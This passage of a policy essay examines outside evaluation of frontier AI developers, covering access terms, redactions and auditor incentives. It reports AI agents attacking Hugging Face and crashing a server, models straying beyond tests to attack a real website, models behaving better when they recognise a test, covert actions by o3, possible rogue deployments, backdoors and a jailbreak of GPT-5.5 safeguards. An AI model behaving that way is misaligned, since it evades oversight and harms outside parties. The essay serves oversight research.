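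AI companies' own employees have less formal power than the trustees. In late July 2026, 1,224 people who work at frontier AI companies published an open letter (reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow development later, not for an immediate slowdown. By one count, which used LinkedIn for the size of each workforce, the signers included about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff.

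Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Some signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, already had considerable influence over their companies. Signing gave an ordinary engineer no right to information, a meeting or a vote. By the same count, OpenAI had 10,473 employees. If they all worked in Germany for an ordinary German company, they would elect eight of the 16 members of its supervisory board.

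Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also wrote to its board, asking for safety audits by independent organisations. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI fully agreed with their suggestions, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*. This agreement did not oblige the board to do anything.

### When the law requires consent

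Perhaps the law grants rights to information and consultation fairly freely, but requires consent only for decisions about a person's own body, home, land or work.

| Case | Who takes part | In what decision | Kind of right | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German supervisory board | Employees | Choice of managers; some major decisions | Appointment of half the board | The chair, whom shareholders can choose |
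| Works council | Elected staff | Technology that can monitor employees | Consent | A conciliation board with a neutral chair |
| Aarhus Convention | People affected and environmental groups | Permits for industrial sites | Information and consultation | The authority, subject to court review |
| Indigenous peoples' rights | Indigenous communities | Projects on their land | Consultation, sometimes consent | Usually the government, subject to court review |
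| Medical research | Each participant | Use of his or her own body | Consent | The participant |
| *State v. Shack* | Workers living on a farm | Who may visit them | Access for their visitors | A court |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Directors of the foundation | Safety decisions and releases | Consent | The foundation, which can replace the company's directors |
| Anthropic's trust | Five trustees | Membership of the board | Appointment and some information | A supermajority of shareholders can change the rules |
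| Employees' letter | 1,224 employees | The pace of AI development | None | The companies and governments |

The guess fits most of these cases, although nine selected examples cannot show how common each kind of right is. It even overstates the strength of consent, since Indigenous communities are often only consulted about their own land, and a conciliation board can overrule a works council.

OpenAI's committee is only an apparent exception. It can refuse a release that has nothing to do with its members' bodies or homes, but it belongs to the foundation that controls the company. Its approval right therefore divides the owner's power between two parts of the same organisation and gives none to outsiders.

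Finland is a better counterexample. Under its Nuclear Energy Act (1987), the government could approve a nuclear power station or waste repository only if the host municipality's council was in favour. In January 2000, Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 to accept a spent-fuel repository that two power companies had planned. Residents could thus veto, through their elected council, a dangerous facility on land they did not own. However, it was easy to see whose council should vote because the danger had a location, whereas an AI-assisted cyberattack could strike anywhere.

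American courts have been wary of giving neighbours such a veto directly. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), a Seattle ordinance allowed a home for elderly poor people only if the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet consented. The US Supreme Court struck this down because the neighbours could refuse for selfish reasons or for none, and nobody could review their decision. In *Cusack v. City of Chicago* (1917), the Court had upheld an ordinance that let neighbours decide on billboards. It reasoned that the city could ban billboards outright because they endangered the neighbourhood, so the neighbours' consent only lifted a valid ban. A law that gave a panel of citizens a veto over AI releases would therefore look more defensible if the legislature had first found unapproved models dangerous, and if the panel had to give reasons that a court could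 review.

### Which of these rights reach an evaluation

Only OpenAI's committee has a right that clearly extends to safety evaluations. It can ask for more data before it approves a model, and if the company wants to release the model soon, it has a strong reason to run the test that would supply that data. But the committee's power doesn't give outside evaluators a right of access or let the public see the results.

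Some of the other rights apply to parts of an evaluation. If researchers study how much a model helps volunteers with a harmful task, ordinary research rules may require the volunteers' consent. If a developer recorded everything its German staff typed to its internal agents so that evaluators could look for misbehaviour, the records would also show what the staff were doing. A works council could refuse to agree until the company promised not to use the records to judge anyone's performance. That might delay the monitoring, but employees who trusted the promise would have less reason to hide things.

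The Aarhus Convention could give people living near a data centre a say if the site had its own large gas-fired power station, letting them object to the station's emissions but not to the AI models run in the data centre.

American workplace safety law comes closer to what advocates of public participation want. It lets an employee representative accompany a federal inspector around the site, so the people at risk can point out what the inspector might miss. A legislature that created inspections of AI developers could add a similar right for staff, and perhaps for a patients' group when the model was meant for ambulances. The Brazilian patient would be harder to include, because she has no workplace or permit hearing that would give her a place. The rules on emergency research show that the law can protect people before anyone knows who they are, but those rules give her no veto, only community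 consultation and published results.

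## Whether evaluation by permission gives findings that can be trusted

Almost every outside evaluation of a frontier model in 2026 took place with the developer's permission, although the European Commission now has the power to compel one. A developer that gives permission also sets the terms, which limit how much evaluators can find out. It decides afterwards whether to invite them back, and the hope of another invitation may affect how much they are willing to report. Someone like the Brazilian patient has to judge the findings from what the evaluators publish and whatever they disclose about their working conditions.

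### Four developers that could leave quietly

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before answering, and told METR how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

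METR's arrangement was a real improvement on OpenAI's published contract terms, under which an assessor needs written approval for anything it publishes. But METR describes several weaknesses in it, including that any company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information. Suppose ten developers join a similar exercise and four monitor their agents badly. Three of those four read their private reports and leave. The public report then covers seven developers, one of which has bad monitoring, so a reader would put the rate at about 14 percent when it was really 40 percent. There is no public sign that any company left METR's pilot, but the terms allowed companies to leave without public notice.

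The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and several details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgment. It disputed redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because a legislator or a hospital might particularly want to know which of the four companies had the worst monitoring.

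Under these terms, bad news in the report is more credible than the absence of bad news. METR had good reason to be careful before writing that the companies' agents could plausibly go rogue, and that conclusion still appeared. If the report does not mention a weakness, the weakness may not exist, but a company may also have redacted it, or METR may have decided it was not worth an argument.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. Deeper access does not necessarily make the published findings more complete, because an evaluator who sees more confidential information has more to leave out. METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal data in its later review, but redactions removed important findings from the published version.

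### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had less time when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Their team had two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working as a contractor. METR took no payment from OpenAI, according to CNBC (2026), though OpenAI provided AI usage that METR valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI first agreed to give the researchers two days on its premises. After they noticed gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, but it was not obliged to, and a report written after the planned two days would have been based on much less evidence.

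The investigation covered the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July, so it left out 4 July, when the agents crashed an internal OpenAI server. Critics also complained that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The investigators could not query the model responsible for most of the activity, by one count about 95 percent of it. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would have done something worse in a slightly different situation. There are good security reasons to lock away a model that has just attacked another company, but keeping a copy in an isolated environment for investigators might have met both needs.

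Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. The team mostly used an OpenAI model that was involved in the incident in a minor way. METR found that the analysis sometimes made malicious behaviour sound milder than it was, but saw no clear sign that the AI was lying. With more time, people could have checked more of the agents' work.

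OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report and commented on the draft. METR and Redwood say they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, but removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They did not retract any findings, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said they had worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

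Readers can't easily tell how a change in emphasis has affected a report. An evaluator could write that Heron ranked 40 of 1,000 urgent callers too low or that it ranked 960 correctly. Both sentences are true, but an ambulance service might react differently to them. However, the critics learned about most of these restrictions from the researchers themselves. A reader who knows which days, questions and models an investigation left out can at least avoid treating it as a full account.

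### The safeguards on GPT-5.5

Permission can also end before an evaluator has checked whether the developer fixed a problem. In April 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the institute considered the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. Its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. But UK AISI could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

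Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, accepts that the repair may well have worked, and adds that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. He objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that it had. The people who had broken the earlier safeguards were well placed to judge the new ones, but OpenAI released the model without their confirmation.

The same gap appeared in a smaller exercise later in the year, when METR and Redwood tested how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

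A contract could give evaluators the right to test the final version. Requiring a full retest after every change would discourage late fixes, so evaluators could instead spend a day or two repeating the attacks that had succeeded and looking for close variants. For GPT-5.5, this would have shown whether OpenAI had fixed the known vulnerability, but not whether it had introduced another.

### The promises of September

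After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders much more access than short visits allow. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that in September, Amodei said Anthropic would let evaluators such as METR check whether it kept its safety commitments and assess how well its models were aligned. Anthropic said evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

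On 22 September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments. One is that developers should have time to fix what assessors find before it becomes public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use. Software researchers often allow a fixed period for repairs, and Google's security team, Project Zero, normally gives companies 90 days. Without a deadline, a developer could postpone publication by working slowly on the repair. Delay is harder to justify for a finding that would not help attackers, such as evidence that a company ignored its own safety policy.

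Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator was controversial because of their business ties. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The evaluators' letter of September 2026 would bar embedded evaluators from having other significant business with the developer, so Accenture would not qualify. Anthropic also pays for Faculty's work. It says it does so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

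In October, the companies and evaluators were still negotiating over who would control the reports. Anthropic had reportedly wanted strict control, but its talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship.

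Supervising newcomers for a period makes some sense, since an inexperienced evaluator may misunderstand a model or accidentally disclose a secret. But a new evaluator must then satisfy the company it evaluates before it can publish freely, and one that began with a harsh report might never gain that freedom. If the company's right to approve reports lapsed automatically after a fixed period, newcomers would have less reason to be lenient.

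### Three dismissals and two accounts

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Its first statement, on 1 October, accused three people of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The alleged violations included work involving an external evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

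Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that the three researchers also denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

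OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In the statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. It said it would not discuss the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

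The public evidence does not settle which account is right. OpenAI may know of a serious breach that it cannot describe without disclosing more of the same information. Or the researchers may have shared what they thought their jobs required, under unclear rules. All three had openly criticised the AI industry for weeks before they lost their jobs, which somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent, but criticising a company on social media is quite different from giving an evaluator evidence against it.

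The dismissals have probably already made evaluations harder. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside organisations. He has an interest in the dispute, and OpenAI rejects his account. Still, the company could publish a list of what staff may tell an evaluator without asking first, which would reduce this fear without conceding anything about the three cases.

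### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations that would work inside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, had published its own terms three days earlier. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The table compares the agreements with what the developers promised in September.

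| | Duration | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September pledges | Continuing | Like an employee's | Developers may protect sensitive information | Evaluators control their findings |
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, which can explain the effect of redactions |
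| METR | A pilot whose second assessment is agreed only in outline | Model versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Presumably OpenAI's usual practice of removing confidential material | Findings to follow |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information | One report, with no results on models used only internally |
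| Goodfire | A pilot | Internal models, to monitor and debug training | Presumably the same practice | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in one run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

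None of the four agreements matches the pledge. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Employees can normally read the company's internal Slack messages and talk to any colleague, but the embedded evaluators have no access to Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. She said interviews matter because staff "tell you what you're missing", as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

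OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally.

"Employee-like" is also rather vague, because employees at a large developer do not all have the same access. OpenAI's own researchers could not use the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so an evaluator with the same access could not have used it either. In October, METR proposed a clearer standard, under which evaluators would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have. For example, a person testing the monitoring system would need its source code but might not need the company's sales figures.

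Although thezvi welcomed the agreements as a voluntary first step, he pointed out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had made this check one of the main tasks of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Even if an alignment test finds that a model deceives people, it will not show whether managers received a warning and released the model anyway.

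Transluce negotiated some useful protections. It takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing and equipment. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. The committee can stop a release, so a finding could matter even if the public never saw it.

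The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. Suppose Transluce finds that a model OpenAI uses for its own research deceives its users, while the released models do not. The public report would cover only the released models, so even a careful reader could wrongly conclude that the internal model is honest too. Transluce could tell the committee, but it could not use its report to warn anyone outside OpenAI.

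Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for that work, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its research could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it should carry less weight as independent evidence that they are safe.

The three dismissed researchers all objected to the November terms, which they thought would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticised the company for setting different terms for each evaluator. Some variation is sensible because Goodfire and METR do different work, but a common minimum would stop a developer from giving the best terms to the least demanding evaluator.

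Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers when redactions weaken their conclusions, which is one improvement on the terms METR and Redwood had in the summer. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each, and OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site. The evaluators wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

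By late November, none of the four organisations had published results under the new agreements. Transluce's pilot runs until about mid-January 2027, and Transluce plans to follow it with a second assessment lasting roughly eight weeks. The second assessment should have broader access and include information on how test results influence OpenAI's release decisions.

### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

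These cases suggest ways permission could distort findings, but they do not show how large the effect is. To measure it, someone would have to compare evaluators that companies chose with similar ones they did not. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made this comparison for pollution auditors in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution board. The board approved the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. Researchers worked with the board on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half stayed under the old system, and the rest got a new one with four parts.

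1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

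Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. So for every 100 factories, the auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those, more than half, were over the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors had invented them.

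Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more honestly at the factories that had not chosen them. This suggests that the incentives, not just the auditors' character, caused the false reports.

The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical variation in readings between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

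The experiment tested all four changes together, so the effect of random assignment without the central fee or the back-checks is unknown. But the results show that official approval was not enough to keep auditors honest.

### What carries over to AI

The result for approved auditors gives reason to doubt some proposals to license evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, provides for independent verification organisations. Fathom, the policy nonprofit that proposed such organisations, wants the government to license them. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to please developers. The Gujarat auditors did much the same despite having official approval. A licence may therefore do little to prevent leniency if a developer can pick any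 licensed organisation and pay it directly.

Changing who pays would help with evaluators like Faculty, which Anthropic pays. It would change little for METR, which already refuses payment but depends on the companies for access. Factories in Gujarat had a legal duty to let auditors in, but AI developers have no such duty and could turn away an evaluator assigned by a central body. Random assignment would only work if the evaluator also had a right of access.

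There are far fewer AI evaluators than pollution auditors, and they specialise. Drawing lots among all of them might send an expert on viruses to test a model for deception. A central body could hold a separate draw for each kind of risk and let developers object to an evaluator with a real conflict of interest. Even a draw between two qualified teams would be useful, because a developer allowed to choose may give all the work to the more lenient team, while a fair draw gives each team about half, however strict it is.

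Back-checks carry over best to automated tests. A second team can run the same questions on the same version of a model and compare the scores, if the developer keeps that version and the settings. Checking a fifth of the 44 major models released between January and mid-November would mean checking about nine, which would take one team 180 working days at 20 days each. Interviews and open-ended attempts to break a safeguard are harder to repeat, because a second team may fail through bad luck or lack of skill.

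Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, but there is no public evidence that METR, Apollo or Transluce has done so, and METR has published findings that embarrassed the companies. The more likely problem with AI evaluations is that evaluators omit something or describe it too gently. Repeating a test would not reveal this, but a second team could read the same transcripts and write its own summary before seeing the first one. Large differences between the summaries would show that the findings depended heavily on each team's judgment.

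Honest reports may also have less effect on AI developers than on factories. The pollution board had a numerical limit for dust and could punish a factory that broke it. AI evaluators have few agreed limits, and in most places nobody has to act on what they find. A related experiment in Gujarat shows that checking more often is not enough. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports that doubling the inspections of some factories led to more citations for violations. But the board did not impose costly penalties any more often, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

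A similar experiment with AI evaluators would be difficult but possible. There are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups, but together they release dozens of models a year. Half of those models could go to evaluators chosen by the developer and half to evaluators chosen at random, and another team could repeat a sample of the tests. With only about 22 models in each group, the experiment would miss a small difference in honesty, but it would probably detect one as large as Gujarat's.

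## Whether deep access can be given without giving the model away

Even with fair terms and plenty of time, an evaluator can miss a danger if she sees only what a model writes. Evaluators therefore want to examine models' internal workings and learn how companies trained them. Developers worry that someone with this access could copy the weights or pass valuable methods to a rival. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason to show sensitive information to a few evaluators rather than publish it. The risk to the company depends on what an evaluator can see and how much of it she could take away.

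### Three levels of access

The table shows the levels AL1 to AL3, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed in January 2026. Each level includes everything in the one before. Activations, in the last column, are the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to the model, its earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version; its written reasoning; a switch for the safety classifiers | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; the probability of each word the model produces | Full access to activations and classifiers; freedom to change how fine-tuning works |
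| Information | Topics in the training data; the system prompt; the safeguards and how well they perform | How the developer ran its own tests; settings for the model's tools | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Many evaluators don't get even AL1 access. SecureBio had four days with Astra, and Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Both periods fell far short of AL1.

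More of one kind of access does not always make up for a lack of another. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data. An evaluator with only three days will get little use out of a thousand pages of internal reports.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now without much risk, but they are more cautious about AL3. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that these methods find more problems came mostly from models that anyone can download.

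### When a model recognises the test

The best argument for giving evaluators access to more than a model's outputs is that the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 20 percent of the tasks it thinks are real, but in only 5 percent of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises four tests in five, an evaluator will see it break the rule 8 percent of the time, while users will see it do so 20 percent of the time. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 8 percent more precisely.

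An evaluator who can read a model's reasoning can look for mentions of a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing this down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test 0.8 percent of the time, but its activations showed unspoken awareness 6.5 percent of the time. Using another technique for turning activations into text, Anthropic found signs of it 16 percent of the time.

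A model's awareness that it is being tested is a problem only if it changes what the model does. Apollo and OpenAI tested this on o3, an older OpenAI model, by editing its written reasoning partway through a task and counting covert actions, in which the model secretly did something it was not supposed to do. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, while inserting such passages elsewhere lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Anthropic also found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour when it suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6.

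Apollo wants evaluators to be able to at least read the model's raw reasoning, fine-tune the model, test versions with fewer safeguards, and see activations. It calls this white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues include the first three in AL1 or AL2. The o3 experiment required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, not access to the weights. A developer that refuses AL3 could still agree to most of Apollo's list.

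Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, though the Mythos figures come from Anthropic. A more serious concern is that the techniques may not measure what they seem to. A program that looks for test awareness in a model's activations might instead be responding to how tidy and artificial the tasks are. Suppressing a pattern in the activations might also damage the model and cause misbehaviour that no user would see.

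Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. This seems sensible because it would stop a company from relying in its safety case on a method that no outsider could check, without forcing it to build tools that nobody has tried.

### One question at three levels

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Heron could break into a hospital's computer network without human help. She builds a simulated network and runs 300 attempts.

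At AL1 she uses a helpful-only version of Heron, and it fails all 300 attempts. Dividing three by the number of failures, a common rule of thumb, gives her about 95 percent confidence that Heron's success rate on this test is below 1 percent. But a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 74 percent chance of failing 300 in a row, and a patient attacker could make thousands of attempts. Heron's reasoning shows ordinary confusion in most attempts. In some it gives up early, and she can't tell why.

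With AL2, she can look up how likely Heron was to choose a different command. She finds a route into the network that requires two unusual commands. Heron had a one in 50 chance of choosing the first, and then a one in 20 chance of choosing the second, so it would take this route about once in 1,000 attempts. She learns this without running thousands more attempts. She then fine-tunes Heron on 200 solved exercises from other networks, and it succeeds in 60 of 300 new attempts. She can conclude that anyone able to fine-tune Heron could make it dangerous. She still doesn't know whether the exercises taught it to break in or brought out an ability it already had.

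At AL3 she returns to the version she has not fine-tuned. Its activations suggest that it recognised a test in many of the failed attempts. When she suppresses that pattern and reruns the test, Heron succeeds in 45 of 300 attempts, so it very probably had the ability all along and held back. If it had still failed every time, she could be more confident that it lacked the ability, although an attacker might know a trick she didn't try.

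A company's board might have decided to release Heron based on the AL1 results, but after seeing the AL3 results it would probably wait, or at least strengthen the safeguards first.

### How access can become appropriation

An evaluator's access becomes what Schlager and Ostrom call withdrawal if she leaves with something she or a rival company could use. She could copy the weights, collect enough outputs to train an imitation, or remember how the company builds its models.

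Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated these and other dangers for each type of access. They wrote for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on discussions with 39 experts. They rated the risk of theft as high for permission to read a model's internals and medium for ordinary queries. They consider permission to change the internals the most dangerous type of access overall, because someone could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. A developer could avoid lasting damage by keeping a separate copy on its own servers for the evaluator to alter, then deleting it. They describe their ratings, which are expert judgments, as indicative.

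Grey-box access can reveal some of a model's design. Researchers have used the probabilities a commercial model assigned to words to work out the size of its internal layers and recover part of one layer. This exposed secret information about the model, but far too little to make a working copy.

Training an imitation of a model requires only the model's outputs, so any customer can try it. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through ordinary access to OpenAI's models. The risk of imitation is therefore a weak reason to keep evaluators away from a model already on sale, but a better reason to be careful with unreleased models and with raw reasoning, which shows an imitator how the model reached its answers.

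Methods are the hardest thing to protect, because an evaluator can remember them and take them to another developer. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes. If the evaluator's connection can send out at most one gigabyte a day, copying the model would take her more than five years. But she could describe a clever change to the last month of training in one sentence, so the data limit doesn't protect methods.

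This makes the information in AL3 a bigger problem than its access to activations. A company can let an evaluator study activations on its own servers without explaining how it trained the model, but once it shares its training methods, it can't take that knowledge back. That knowledge may be very valuable, since The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations before possible stock market listings.

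### What has leaked so far

There is no well-known public case of an evaluator passing a closed model's weights or training methods to a rival. The nearest case Hurel and colleagues describe is from February 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including the weights, soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Meta had given the researchers copies without restricting what they could do with them, so the leak is weak evidence about the risk from evaluators who use a model on the developer's servers.

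Two of their other examples involve people who were not evaluators. American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the computing systems Google uses to train AI. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to the public. Developers already share secrets with many employees and contractors, so a few evaluators may not add much risk. But companies disclose few incidents, and few evaluators have had deep access for long, so the lack of known leaks by evaluators is only mildly reassuring.

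METR's security record is the best documented. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a bug in the app, which AI had largely written, turned off the login. An attacker found the server and got a key to a developer's public models by asking an agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, METR (2026) disclosed in August. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of computing and the developer had provided the credits free, without a spending limit.

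In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's systems. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results through its public website. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it also held some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had probed the same part of the website, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

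The consequences were minor, though partly by luck. If the stolen key had opened an unreleased model, three weeks of heavy use would have given the thief plenty of material for imitating it. But METR lists keys, model outputs and facts about training among the sensitive material it holds, and not weights, so someone who broke into METR could not have taken a whole model. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and put spending alerts on keys where it can.

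In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had strayed beyond tests at UK AISI and Irregular. Nobody stole anything in these incidents. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and it found 19 cases of models from two developers going too far, including two cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's monitoring caught the problem three days after the test began, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. At Irregular, a model had internet access that it should not have had, and it attacked a real website because a fictional target had the same name.

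OpenAI's promised review of outside testing covers requests for internet access or weaker safeguards and when to stop a test, but the company announced no finished rules in August. Both failures were in how the testers isolated the models, which is a reason to improve test environments but does not show that evaluators cannot keep secrets.

### Keeping the weights where they are

The simplest protection is for evaluators to work on the developer's premises and computers. Anthropic has given METR's six embedded staff company hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. METR's access is deep in some respects, but these restrictions mean it falls short of AL3.

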